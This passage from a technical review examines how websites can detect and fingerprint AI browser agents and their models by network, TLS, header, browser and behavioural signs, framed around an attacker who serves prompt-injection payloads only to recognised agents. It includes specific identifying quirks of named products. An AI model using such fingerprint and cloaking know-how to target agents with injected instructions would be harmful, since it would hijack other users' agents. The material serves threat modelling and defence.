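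The same applies to models. Nine of the 14 in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study ran on the researchers' own hardware, so an attacker who recognised one could obtain a copy and test payloads on it in private. When both the harness and the model are closed, an attacker who recognises them knows which black-box system to buy access to. A threat model should therefore specify the attacker's access to each component, because "black-box" or "white-box" may describe only one of them.

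These terms also apply to knowledge of a defender's tools. Kang and colleagues reverse the usual roles, treating the website as the defender and the agent as the adversary, which tries to pass for a person to collect protected content. They consider an agent that doesn't know which traits the site checks. They also consider an adversary with grey-box knowledge of the detector, who knows that the site looks at request timing, encrypted connections, request headers and behaviour, but not which exact features it uses. They expect a convincing imitation across all four to take considerable resources, but leave testing this to future work.

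### Known agents, strangers and guesses

Lugoloobi and colleagues classify attackers by how complete their list of agents is. In the closed-set setting, the attacker assumes that every visitor is one of $K$ known agents and picks the most likely. In the open-set setting, the attacker must also recognize when a visitor is none of them. The researchers simulated the open-set setting by removing one agent from the training data, training a classifier on the rest, and checking whether it could separate the missing agent's visits from those of the known agents. They repeated this for every agent, and the classifier usually did better than chance, though not reliably.

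Which agents an attacker knows about is a separate question from how finely it can distinguish them. One attacker might have a complete list of products but know nothing about models, while another might recognise only three exact versions of one harness. A real website faces the open-set problem, since new agents keep appearing. A closed-set classifier has to label every new agent as one it already knows, and a high confidence threshold doesn't fully protect the attacker, because the classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label. Zychlinski's rule of showing the harmless page to any visitor the server can't identify therefore works only if the server can detect that a visitor is unknown. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that detecting an unknown agent is useful even without identifying it, because the server's owner can then collect data on the agent and add it to the list.

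A different scheme comes from digital forensics, where investigators have begun to use language models to examine seized devices. The attacker is a suspect who plants text on a phone or laptop to try to mislead the model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of attacker knowledge. At K1, the suspect knows only that an investigation might happen. At K2, the suspect knows what type of tool the investigators use or what job the model does, such as summarising chat logs. At K3, the suspect knows the exact product, model, system prompts and workflow.

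K3 combines two kinds of knowledge that the table separates, knowing which product is used and knowing its prompts. Breitinger and colleagues explain that the two often go together because a commercial forensic product comes with the same prompts and workflows for every customer, so a suspect can study it offline. Someone at K1 who guesses the product correctly is then close to K3 without any access to the investigation. Breitinger and colleagues also note that the suspect has to study the right version, because prompts probably change between releases, and that a suspect who can't guess the product needs an attack that works on several.

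The offline argument is stronger for web agents because an attacker who controls a website can observe the visiting agent before choosing a payload. A suspect has to plant the text before the investigators choose or start their tool, and never sees that tool at work. The web attacker can study several agents in advance, prepare a payload for each, and use the visitor's fingerprint to choose which one to serve.

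Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria showed that an attacker could feasibly collect records of agents' visits, though their purpose was to help websites detect agents. They collected 1,000 visits from each of seven agents, giving each visit its own random web address so they knew which agent produced each record. They needed subscriptions or credits for the models, but no help from the vendors.

### Should defenders assume specific knowledge?

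The argument for assuming the worst about what an attacker knows is based on Kerckhoffs' principle, that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883, when armies sent orders by telegraph and the enemy could capture a codebook in the field. Cryptographers contrast it with "security through obscurity", as the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* does. Designers can follow the principle without publishing their systems.

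An agent's fingerprint is hard to change quickly, because it comes from the browser, harness and model that a company supplies to all its customers. An army has the same problem with a cipher machine that thousands of people use, though it can change a key overnight. The fingerprint is also easy to obtain without spying, because the company sells access to the agent to anyone who pays. Even for new devices in general, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin has recalled a former American security official telling him to assume that serial number 1 went to the Kremlin. On this argument, a defender should assume that the attacker can recognise the agent and has tested payloads on it.

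An update to an agent may make an attacker's knowledge out of date, but only until someone studies the new version, which attackers receive at about the same time as customers. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as vendors release new models, and say that it will need regular updates. They did not test it on later versions, so the rate of decline is unknown. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria could not stop the commercial products from updating during their study, and found that most of the fingerprints changed little. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, producing several browser fingerprints over time. An update may also defeat the payload while leaving the fingerprint intact, or the reverse.

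Settings are a better reason for doubt, at least with agents that run on the user's own machine. In the same study, the number of browser fingerprints from most local agents closely tracked the number of computers the researchers tested them on, so an attacker who has studied an agent on one laptop may not recognise its browser on another. Cloud agents vary less because the provider chooses the computer. Manus, for example, produced the same fingerprint in nearly 97% of its visits. Customisation can also make a local agent easier to recognise. Skyvern replaced some details of the real machine with fixed values that were the same on macOS and Linux.

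A user's instructions can also change how an agent behaves. When the researchers asked the agents to type with individual keystrokes, only Claude for Chrome switched from its usual method. An attacker who had studied only its default behaviour could have missed this change.

Keeping a list of fingerprints up to date costs an attacker money. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that collecting their data took about three days and $2,890 in fees for the models they reached through paid services. Retraining the classifier on all 14 models took about three seconds. If the fees cover only the main experiment, in which five paid models each attempted 1,050 tasks, they come to about 55 cents per task. An attacker could spend less, since roughly a third of the data was enough to approach the best results. But the fees don't include the cost of the two high-end graphics processors that ran the other nine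 models, and the attacker would have to collect new data for each new harness and often for each new website.

That might put off a lone fraudster, but attackers can share the work, and defenders already do part of it. Attackers could use the code and recorded visits that both research groups released, and the identifying details that OpenAI publishes about its own agents. Zychlinski calls for a systematic catalogue of the fingerprints of major agents to help developers defend them, and attackers could use that too.

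Each reply gives a reason why recognition sometimes fails, but occasional failures don't protect agents well. A server that shows unrecognised visitors a harmless page loses little when it misses an agent, and can wait for the next one. A defender who relies on the agent going unrecognised needs the server to miss it on every visit that matters. And while an army can decide when to change its keys, the defender can't control when the attacker learns to recognise the agent.

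A developer could randomise the fingerprint, as Zychlinski suggests, to try to make it work more like a key. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker would then know the method but not the values chosen for a particular visit. This protects the agent only if ordinary visitors also have those values and nothing else about the visit reveals the agent.

Specific knowledge is therefore the right assumption for testing a defence, but it is a poor estimate of what most attackers know today. The scans of the open web found mostly crude prompts addressed to any model that read them. A company that wants to predict its losses needs to know how common each kind of attacker is. The principle also covers only what an attacker can learn by obtaining the product, which includes the agent's fingerprint and usual behaviour but not the user's task. However, an attacker can often guess the task from the page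 the agent opens. If the page lists Friday flights to Lisbon, the user probably wants to take one.

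## How well do general automation signatures reveal an agent?

An attacker who has never studied a particular product can still look for signs that software is driving the browser. The timing of each sign matters as well as its reliability, because a cloaking server has to send some page in reply to the first request. When that request arrives, the server has only the visitor's network address, the opening messages of the encrypted connection and the request headers. It can see the browser's internal settings after a script on the page has run, and it can observe typing and scrolling only after the visitor starts to type or scroll.

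### Signs in the first request

Public databases list which network addresses belong to hosting companies, which can reveal an agent running in the cloud. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,383 visits to test sites by six web agents and several older automation tools. ChatGPT Agent always came from one company's network, and a reputation service labelled 88% of its addresses as hosting. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern were much harder to spot this way. Each arrived through more than 30 networks, and the service labelled only 2% and 1% of their addresses as hosting, because both companies use residential proxies, which pass traffic through home connections. Since agents can use these proxies, a home address is poor evidence that a visitor is a person, although a data-centre address is still good evidence of software.

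The next clue comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser opens a TLS connection with an unencrypted message that lists the ciphers and extensions it supports. The list depends on the networking software, so a simple script that claims to be Chrome often sends a list that Chrome would not. Most web agents drive a real Chrome or Chromium browser, so their lists look like Chrome's.

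Some of the remaining differences may come from the host computer rather than the agent. Kang and colleagues found that four of their six agents listed ciphers in one order of preference and two in another. They think this probably reflects whether the host computer has hardware support for the AES cipher. Other differences come from the agent's own software. About 13% of Skyvern's connections had a feature that suggests a program other than Chrome was sending some requests. HTTP/2, which carries many requests over one connection, once let browsers give each request a priority weight. Browser Use gave its third request a weight of 220, while the other five agents gave theirs 256.

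Request headers contain more obvious mistakes. Many agents run a headless browser (one without a visible window), and Chrome's headers can identify this mode. The table gives the share of requests with each anomaly in Kang and colleagues' recordings.

| Sign in the headers | AutoGen | Browser Use | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | Skyvern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name "HeadlessChrome" in the browser-brand header | 93% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
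| No preferred language | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two headers that name different browsers | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request labels that contradict each other | 0% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutoGen's User-Agent string usually named Microsoft Edge while a newer header named headless Chrome, probably because someone had changed only one of them. Browser Use avoided the two most common signs but broke the rules for a group of headers that describe what each request is for and where it came from. For example, it is a violation to label a request for an image embedded in a page as if no page had triggered it. Skyvern had none of the four anomalies, and Kang and colleagues judged its headers the most like those from a person's browser.

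They also report that all six agents sent their headers in a different order on almost every page load, and suggest that the agents reorder them to suit the task. This is hard to believe, since the browser and the harness assemble the headers and the model normally never sees them. A logging artefact seems at least as likely. Any such artefact probably had little effect on the main results, because removing header order along with several other traits barely changed how well headers identified people.

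### Signs inside the browser

Browser makers added the `navigator.webdriver` property so that a page's scripts can detect when automation software controls the browser. Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed adding it to Chrome because web developers were already detecting automation in various less obvious ways. Mozilla's *Navigator* documentation describes it as a way for "co-operating" browsers to inform a page that they are automated, for example so that the page can behave differently during a test. Chrome sets the property to true when it starts in headless mode or with its automation setting switched on.

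Fayolle and colleagues found that the `navigator.webdriver` property was the main reason the standard automation frameworks Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer were still easy to detect. Legitimate testers have no reason to hide it. Many web agents use the same frameworks, but their developers can start the browser differently or override the value. A true value is strong evidence of automation, but a false value does little to rule it out.

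Scripts can also detect unintended signs of automation. For instance, they can check whether the browser allows notifications or access to sensors, and most of these queries failed in ChatGPT Agent and in Crawl4AI, an open-source agent. A browser set up for automation may lack features ordinary browsers have, and its screen size or number of processor cores may be unusual because it runs on a rented virtual machine.

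Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify each visitor as one of the agents, one of the automation frameworks or a human user. It was right 59.6% of the time using network addresses alone, 45.4% using TLS alone, 93.1% using browser traits alone and 99.3% using all three. However, a server can use browser traits only after it has sent a page with a script on it.

### Signs in typing, scrolling and pointing

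Automation software lets a developer give the browser commands such as "put this text in that box" or "bring this button into view", which the browser carries out in ways that a hand cannot. In Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria's recordings, four of seven agents entered text all at once by default, by pasting it or changing the contents of the box directly. The other three pressed keys, with average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

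The agents also scrolled in jumps, some of which took no measurable time. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria attribute single direct jumps to agents that work from the page's code and series of shorter jumps to agents that work from screenshots. All seven agents moved the pointer straight to its target.

Any one of these signs can mislead. People paste text too, password managers fill in forms without a keystroke, and phone users have no mouse pointer. Several signs that agree are better evidence, but they take time to collect, and a visitor who reads one page and leaves may provide almost no evidence.

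### The MARK study

Kang and colleagues' system, MARK, combines four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, the TLS and HTTP/2 connection, the headers, and behaviour on the page. To collect this evidence, they built a seven-page site designed to make agents behave differently from one another. The site had working submit buttons, a submit button that did nothing, and a button that appeared only while the pointer was over its panel. It also had a panel of text to scroll through, a quiz whose hidden labels did not match the visible answers, and a confirmation message that arrived up to three seconds late.

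Six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents) each went through the site 30 times with the same instructions. Thirty people each went through it once. Three traditional crawlers (Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch) each visited it 30 times, following links in their usual way.

The researchers then trained a classifier made of 200 partly random decision trees and tested it on visits it had not been trained on. The table shows its overall accuracy at naming the visitor and its F1 score for recognising people. F1 combines precision (the share of visits labelled human that were human) with recall (the share of human visits that were labelled human), and runs from 0 to 1. For the last column, they removed traits that might identify a particular computer or network instead of the kind of visitor.

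| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for people | F1 for people, without source traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TLS and HTTP/2 | 76.7% | 0.966 | 0.836 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.952 | 0.938 |
| Behaviour | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All four | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's abstract gives 97% for the combined evidence, while its results and conclusion give 100%. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version.

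For an attacker with only general knowledge, the classifier's scores for people matter more than its overall accuracy. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked so alike at the network level that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from TLS or headers alone. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify which agent is present, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants to know whether the visitor is software.

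The crawlers were the easiest visitors to recognise, because their networking software differs from a browser's. None of them used HTTP/2, and the classifier identified all three perfectly from headers. They also ran no JavaScript, so they left no record of behaviour, and the researchers excluded them from the last two rows of the table. The 100% result therefore covers only people and six agents.

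Accuracy also depends on seeing the whole visit. After three requests, the combined evidence gave a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each kind of visitor) of just over 60%, mostly from headers and TLS. Timing alone scored only about 30%, since it is hard to judge a visitor's pace from a few requests. Behaviour became useful later. An attacker who only needs to tell software from people would probably do better than 60% this early. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site owner could put a harmless page before protected content, watch the visitor there, and then decide what to serve. An attacker could do the same, though some agents would leave before reaching the second page.

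### Why 100% is too good for the open web

All 30 people used the researchers' laptop so that the server would not record their own addresses. This weakens the comparison, because a classifier can score well on "people" by recognising that laptop's connection, without learning anything about people in general. The TLS score fell from 0.966 to 0.836 when the researchers removed source traits, which suggests that the classifier was partly doing this. The behavioural results are less open to this objection, because 30 people type and scroll differently even on one machine.

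But the behavioural score may depend partly on the experiment's design. The classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened and which tasks it had completed. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all of their 30 runs, while the researchers asked the human participants to complete all seven pages and monitored whether they did. A missing last page alone could therefore distinguish four of the six agents from people. Kang and colleagues think those agents list the pages in advance and tend to drop the last one. The agents may do this on other sites too, but a site selling flights, for example, has no fixed list of pages for visitors to complete, so it couldn't check for a missing one.

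A classifier trained on behaviour in one task can perform badly on another. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested a similar classifier on a type of task it had not been trained on, behaviour alone became much less reliable. MARK's tests also used only Chrome and browsers based on it. The study is good evidence that these agents did not behave like people on this site, but weaker evidence of how often a detector would be right elsewhere.

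### Agents in the user's own browser

Most of the network signs depend on where and how the browser is run, and they fade when the agent runs in the user's own browser. For example, in Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude's computer-use agent identified its browser as headless Chrome in every request. But when Fayolle and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside an ordinary browser, its headers gave the version of Chrome installed on the machine. Its TLS connection looked like that of a person using the same browser, and its network address was the user's own.

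Fayolle and colleagues ran their local agents on the same two computers that they used for browsing by hand, so the comparison was harder than MARK's. Using network addresses and TLS together, the classifier separated the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local ones. Using browser traits, it separated nearly everything. However, the human visitors were the researchers, and the training and test data both included visits from the same two machines. The classifier may therefore have learned small differences between particular browser set-ups that would not hold for other users.

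Commercial filters did worse. The researchers put their test sites behind nine defences or combinations of defences, including Google's reCAPTCHA and several Cloudflare products. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, got past all nine when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks. Another Cloudflare filter let through simple download tools that identified themselves by name, apparently because it challenges only traffic from known data centres and the tests came from a university. Companies that sell these filters have to avoid blocking their clients' customers, so cautious settings may explain the results as much as a lack of evidence of automation does.

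Some traces remain on a local machine. Zychlinski points out that a page can look for files that an agent's browser extension loads into it. But finding the extension doesn't show whether the agent or the user is in control, and when a user hands control to the agent partway through a visit, only the behaviour changes. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria warn that agents and people may share browser fingerprints in practice. None did in their data, because the human participants used their own computers instead of the ones the agents ran on.

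DataDome's *how browser vendors are quietly making automation harder to detect* argues that signals such as `navigator.webdriver` date from a time when automation was always distinct from human browsing. DataDome sells bot detection, so it has an interest in saying that the free signals are failing, but its point is sound for agents that share a browser with their users.

### What a false alarm rate does to 10,000 visits

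Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the visitors it flags if agents are rare. In a made-up example, a site gets 100 visits from agents and 9,900 from people, and a detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 95 agents and 99 people, so more than half of the visitors it flags are human, even though it classifies almost 99% of all visits correctly.

Now suppose the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of people. It still flags 95 agents, but only about 10 people. The general rule is

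$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

where $r$ is the share of visits that come from agents, $d$ is the share of agents the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of people it wrongly flags. With $r = 0.01$ and $d = 0.95$, the chance that a flagged visitor is an agent is 49% when $f$ is 1%, and 91% when $f$ is 0.1%.

The published studies don't show which of these detectors an attacker would have. Agents make up a far larger share of their samples than of an ordinary site's visitors. The part of MARK that reached 100% had 180 visits by agents and 30 by people, so even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would rarely flag a person. Thirty people are also too few to measure such small rates. If the true rate were 1%, a test on 30 people would have a 74% chance of producing no false alarms, and at 5% the chance would be 21%. To be reasonably confident that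 the rate is below 0.1%, a study would need to test about 3,000 people on their own computers without a single false alarm.

### An attacker who wants to stay unseen

Each person a detector flags by mistake gets the page with the payload. Many would notice nothing, particularly if the page's styling hides the text, but some might look closer or report the site. If one in a hundred reported it, the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would lead to about one report per 10,000 visits, and the one with a 0.1% rate to about one per 100,000.

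The attacker described earlier would lose nine times as much from exposure as they would gain from a success, so they should act only when at least 90% sure that a visitor is an agent. On these numbers, a flag from the first detector falls far short of that threshold, and a flag from the second just meets it.

A cautious attacker can also accept missing some agents to avoid serving the payload to people. Suppose the server attacks only when it detects a sign that is rare in people's browsers, and that this catches half of the agents and wrongly flags one person in 10,000. It would serve the payload to 50 agents and about one person, so 98% of its targets would be agents. Missing half of the agents would be unacceptable to a site owner trying to keep bots out, but an attacker can tolerate it, so a detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to the danger. An agent whose browser identifies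 itself as headless Chrome on every visit is exposed even to an attacker who can recognise no other sign.

The share of agents among a site's visitors matters just as much, and an attacker can raise it somewhat, for example with a page that ranks well in the searches agents make. If 20% of the page's visitors are agents, the detector with 1% false alarms flags 1,900 agents and 80 people in 10,000 visits, so about 96% of its flags are correct. A detector could therefore work well on such a page even if it would be useless on a busy news site, where agents make up a smaller share of visitors.

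Zychlinski's attacker has to hide from security crawlers as well as people, and the example above left out every kind of bot other than web agents. Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up 30% to 50% of web traffic, and only some of those bots are web agents. MARK's three crawlers stood out because they opened connections differently from a browser, but a security scanner may well use a real browser, since malicious pages often depend on scripts. If that browser is headless Chrome, it will show some of the same signs as the agents in Kang and colleagues' tests. An attacker who serves the payload to every headless browser therefore hides it from nearly all human visitors but may expose it to security scanners.

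## How precisely can a website identify a particular agent or model?

A server that can recognise a particular product can send its payload only to visitors with that product's traits. Security scanners are unlikely to share those traits, so they are unlikely to receive the payload. Researchers have tested how well a site can identify the product, such as ChatGPT Atlas, and the language model behind a visit. Classifiers do both very well when the test visits resemble their training data, but their scores drop, sometimes to chance level, when the task, site or harness changes.

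### Seven products on one test site

The most detailed test of agent products is FP-Agent, by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria. ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern each made 1,000 visits to the researchers' own site, where they booked a flight, shopped for keyboards or replied to a forum thread. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. Scripts on the pages took 418 measurements of each browser and 50 of each visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

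| Evidence | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the agents, an F1 of 0.999 means about one mistake in 1,400 test visits. The 0.80 for browser traits is an average that hides large differences between agents. The classifier reliably identified ChatGPT Agent, Manus, Comet and Skyvern, and its mistakes were on Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which can share one fingerprint.

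The traits that identified the other four were often trivial. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single installed font, Calibri. Manus nearly always reported a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory and no fonts. On Windows, Comet reported one font, Gill Sans, that Claude for Chrome and Browser Use did not. A script can read all of this as soon as the first page loads, so a server may be able to identify some products before the agent clicks on anything.

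The scores also depend on which computers the researchers used. They ran Atlas only on a Mac and could not automate Claude for Chrome on Linux. Browser Use was therefore the only agent on their own machines that appeared as a Linux desktop without Skyvern's altered settings. On a real site, a visitor with the same traits might be Claude for Chrome or a person.

### Quirks that come from the harness

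Behaviour distinguishes the products so well because each harness has its own way of turning "type this text" into browser events. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. A site that checks both the shortcut and the reported operating system can therefore learn more than it would from either alone.

Browser Use clears each text field before filling it in. This fires an extra "change" event, the signal a browser sends to a page when a field's contents change. On the flight-booking form, which has many text fields, Browser Use produced about twice as many of these events as the other agents. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found the clearing step in Browser Use's source code.

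Manus holds each key down for 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a millisecond. The students averaged 97 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 27. A fast typist might match Manus's average, but nobody types that evenly. A fixed delay in the harness probably causes this, though Manus's code is not public.

Skyvern typed text into a field, deleted it all, and typed something equivalent, sometimes several times. The researchers suggest that it may be trying out different versions supplied by the model. If so, this quirk comes partly from the model. The others would probably remain if the model were changed, because they come from code that is not part of the model's input.

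An attacker can't always work out a fingerprint by reading that code. Browser Use's source sets a pause of 18 milliseconds between keys and a hold of 1 millisecond on each key, but the test site recorded pauses of 5 milliseconds and holds of 10. The researchers think the browser queues the key presses and processes them in bursts. If they are right, the recorded timing may also vary with the speed of the user's computer, so an attacker would need recordings of real visits, preferably from more than one machine.

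### A task the classifier has not seen

The near-perfect scores come from test visits that repeated the training tasks, with the same instructions and pages. To see how much this repetition mattered, the researchers trained the classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour | F1, behaviour and browser traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
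| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Forum reply | 0.800 | 0.932 |

Performance fell most on the flight form, probably because it has date pickers, drop-down menus and many short fields that the other tasks lack. Many of the behavioural measurements are counts or averages that depend on what visitors have to do on a page. Browser traits do not depend on the task, which explains why adding them helped so much. But the visits in this test still came from the same computers as before, so the right-hand column shows how the classifier performs on a new task, not on a new user's machine.

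A site owner can avoid the problem of unfamiliar tasks by sending each agent to the site and training on those visits, but the wait for enough activity is harder to avoid. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of the agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a server that had to tell Atlas from Claude for Chrome by behaviour alone might identify the agent only as it was leaving.

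A website receives network evidence before it can observe a visitor's behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues, who used no behavioural data, summarised each visitor's opening TLS message as a short code and found 21 different codes in their data. ChatGPT Agent always produced the same code, which no other tool shared, and the cloud version of Browser Use had its own code in 98% of connections. A server could therefore recognise ChatGPT Agent before sending any part of a page. It could not distinguish Claude for Chrome or OpenClaw from ordinary Chrome at this stage, because their codes matched. ChatGPT Agent was also the only agent running version 141 of Chromium, so its code might identify that browser version rather than the agent, in which case an update could remove it.

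### What Cloudflare blocked

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria also tested the same agents against a widely used commercial filter. They switched on both AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and had each agent repeat the three tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and the researchers suspect that Cloudflare recognised it because it identifies itself.

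FP-Agent detected all seven, but the comparison favours it because its developers had trained it on hundreds of visits by each of these agents to the same site. Cloudflare's filter has to work on millions of sites without training for each one. Cloudflare's paid plans may also do better. The test is good evidence that the free controls mostly catch bots that give their names, which fits Fayolle and colleagues' experience with Cloudflare and other filters. It shows little about how recognisable the six agents would be to someone who had studied them.

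Cloudflare did block some requests during those visits. While Claude for Chrome and Comet worked in a browser on the researchers' machine, their vendors' servers also sent requests to the same site, under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. A small site that received such a request at the same moment as a visit from an ordinary home connection could make a good guess at the product without fingerprinting. Matching the request to a visit would be much harder on a busy site.

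### From the product to the model

A website that identifies the product can sometimes narrow down the model. A visitor using ChatGPT Atlas is almost certainly running an OpenAI model, though the site may not know which one. Browser Use, however, lets developers choose among models from many companies. Even models from the same vendor can behave differently in the same product. When Fayolle and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome on a CAPTCHA that required clicking in the right place, it passed with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it found the right place and failed to carry out the click.

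Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether such differences are enough to identify the model. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks from four existing benchmarks: 600 questions to answer using Wikipedia and 450 products to find on Amazon. At each step, the model received a screenshot and returned an action, which Midscene.js carried out. A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and page changes, with the time of each. The researchers don't run Wikipedia or Amazon, so they had to put the script in the agents' browsers, but a site owner could put the same script on a page. The script never altered the page or prompted the agent for anything, so the agent couldn't notice it from the content.

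The researchers calculated 41 numbers from each session, including the time before the first action, the depth of scrolling, the spread of clicks across the screen, and the share of key presses that were control keys such as Enter or Tab. They trained the classifier on half of the tasks, used a quarter to choose its settings, and tested it on the last quarter.

Timing was the best evidence, especially the variation in the gaps between actions. The harness can't act until the model has answered, so a slow or erratic model leaves long or uneven gaps. Adding random delays made the classifier perform worse only until the researchers retrained it.

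### Where the 96% comes from

The paper's abstract gives an F1 of up to 96%, which is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four task sets. The paper's list of contributions describes the same figure as a macro-F1 across all 14 models, but the paper's detailed results contradict this. The table shows the detailed results for the best of the five types of classifier the researchers tried.

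| Task set | Site | Macro-F1, 14 models | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 79.4% | 96.1% (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 63.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 75.3% | 97.4% (Qwen3.5-27B) | 52.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| WebShop | Amazon | 74.2% | 93.4% (Seed-2.0-Lite) | 45.4% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 72.6% | 87.7% (Qwen3.5-27B) | 57.6% (Gemma-4-26B) |

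The classifier's average score of 73% to 79% is far above the roughly 7% expected from random guessing, but it would still often be wrong about an individual visit. The large commercial models were not the easiest to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%, Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59% and 75%, and GPT-5.4 between 68% and 92%. Each score is based on 75 test sessions, or 38 for DeepShop, so a difference of a few points may be chance.

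Capability alone doesn't explain how the classifier recognises models, even though a model that keeps failing leaves long, messy sessions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.14) between a model's accuracy on the FRAMES questions and how recognisable it was. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised for operating interfaces, answered only 3% of the questions correctly and scored 90% for recognition, while Qwen3.5-27B answered 63% correctly and scored 97%. With only 14 models in the comparison, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

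The number of candidate models on the attacker's list matters more. With two candidates, macro-F1 was about 97% on both task sets tested. It fell to 88% and 85% with six models, and to 78% and 74% with all 14. Grouping the models into families, such as treating both Qwen3.5 models as one, raised the score by at most about three points, so most of the classifier's errors must have been between models from different families.

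### How many actions the site has to see

The scores so far come from complete sessions. To find out how early a site could identify a model, the researchers gave the trained classifier only the first part of each test session.

| Events observed | Average macro-F1 | Models with F1 of at least 0.5, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 of 14 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 5 of 14 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 of 14 |
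| 100 | 0.72 | 13 of 14 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 of 14 |

A single agent step can produce many events. If a harness types "flights to Lisbon" into a search box one key at a time, that produces 17 key presses, so a site with forms to fill in could record 100 events within a few pages. An agent that opens one article, scrolls twice and leaves would produce very few. A cloaking server can't use these events to choose the first page it serves, so it would have to deliver a payload tailored to the model later in the visit.

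Some models can be identified from far fewer events than others. After 10 events, the most recognisable model had an F1 of 0.81, while the median was 0.24. An attacker trying to identify only one model may therefore need much less or much more evidence than average.

### Other tasks, other sites, other harnesses

Lugoloobi and colleagues then tested their classifiers on visits that differed from the training data. In the harness tests, they used six of the 14 models and compared Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots, with Browser Use, which also provides the text of the page's code.

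| What the classifier trained on | Macro-F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The same task set | 73–79% | 7% |
| The other task set on the same site | 41–56% | 7% |
| Both task sets on that site | 71–81% | 7% |
| Both task sets on the other site | 26–30% | 7% |
| The same harness (six models) | 80–83% | 17% |
| The other harness (six models) | 10–21% | 17% |
| Both harnesses together (six models) | 74–81% | 17% |

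The harness made the biggest difference, because it determines which actions are available and how the page reaches the model. On the Wikipedia questions, a classifier trained on one harness scored about 10% on the other, which is worse than guessing. Evidently, a pattern that indicated one model in Midscene.js indicated a different one in Browser Use.

Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but this only helps with harnesses the attacker has already recorded. The researchers did not test a classifier trained on two harnesses against a third. If it also failed on the third, an attacker would have to identify the harness first and keep separate recordings for each. Identifying the harness may not be difficult, since the typing quirks in FP-Agent clearly separate one harness from another.

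The classifier's weak transfer between sites matters little to someone who runs a single fraudulent shop, because they can train it on that shop and use it only there. An advertiser whose content appears on hundreds of sites would have to accept a score nearer 30% or collect recordings on many of them. The advertiser also often can't see what the agent does outside the ad.

Qwen3.5-27B is an extreme case of weak transfer between task sets. It was the easiest model to recognise on FRAMES, at 97%, but its score there was below 2% when the classifier had trained on the other Wikipedia task set instead. When the classifier trained on FRAMES and was tested on the other set, the model's score was below 1%. The paper attributes weak transfer to interactions between the model, task, harness and site. That is plausible for most models, but a 95-point drop between two sets of questions on the same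 site is suspicious. If the researchers collected each model's sessions for a task set in one batch, the classifier may also have learned something about that batch, such as how busy the server was that day.

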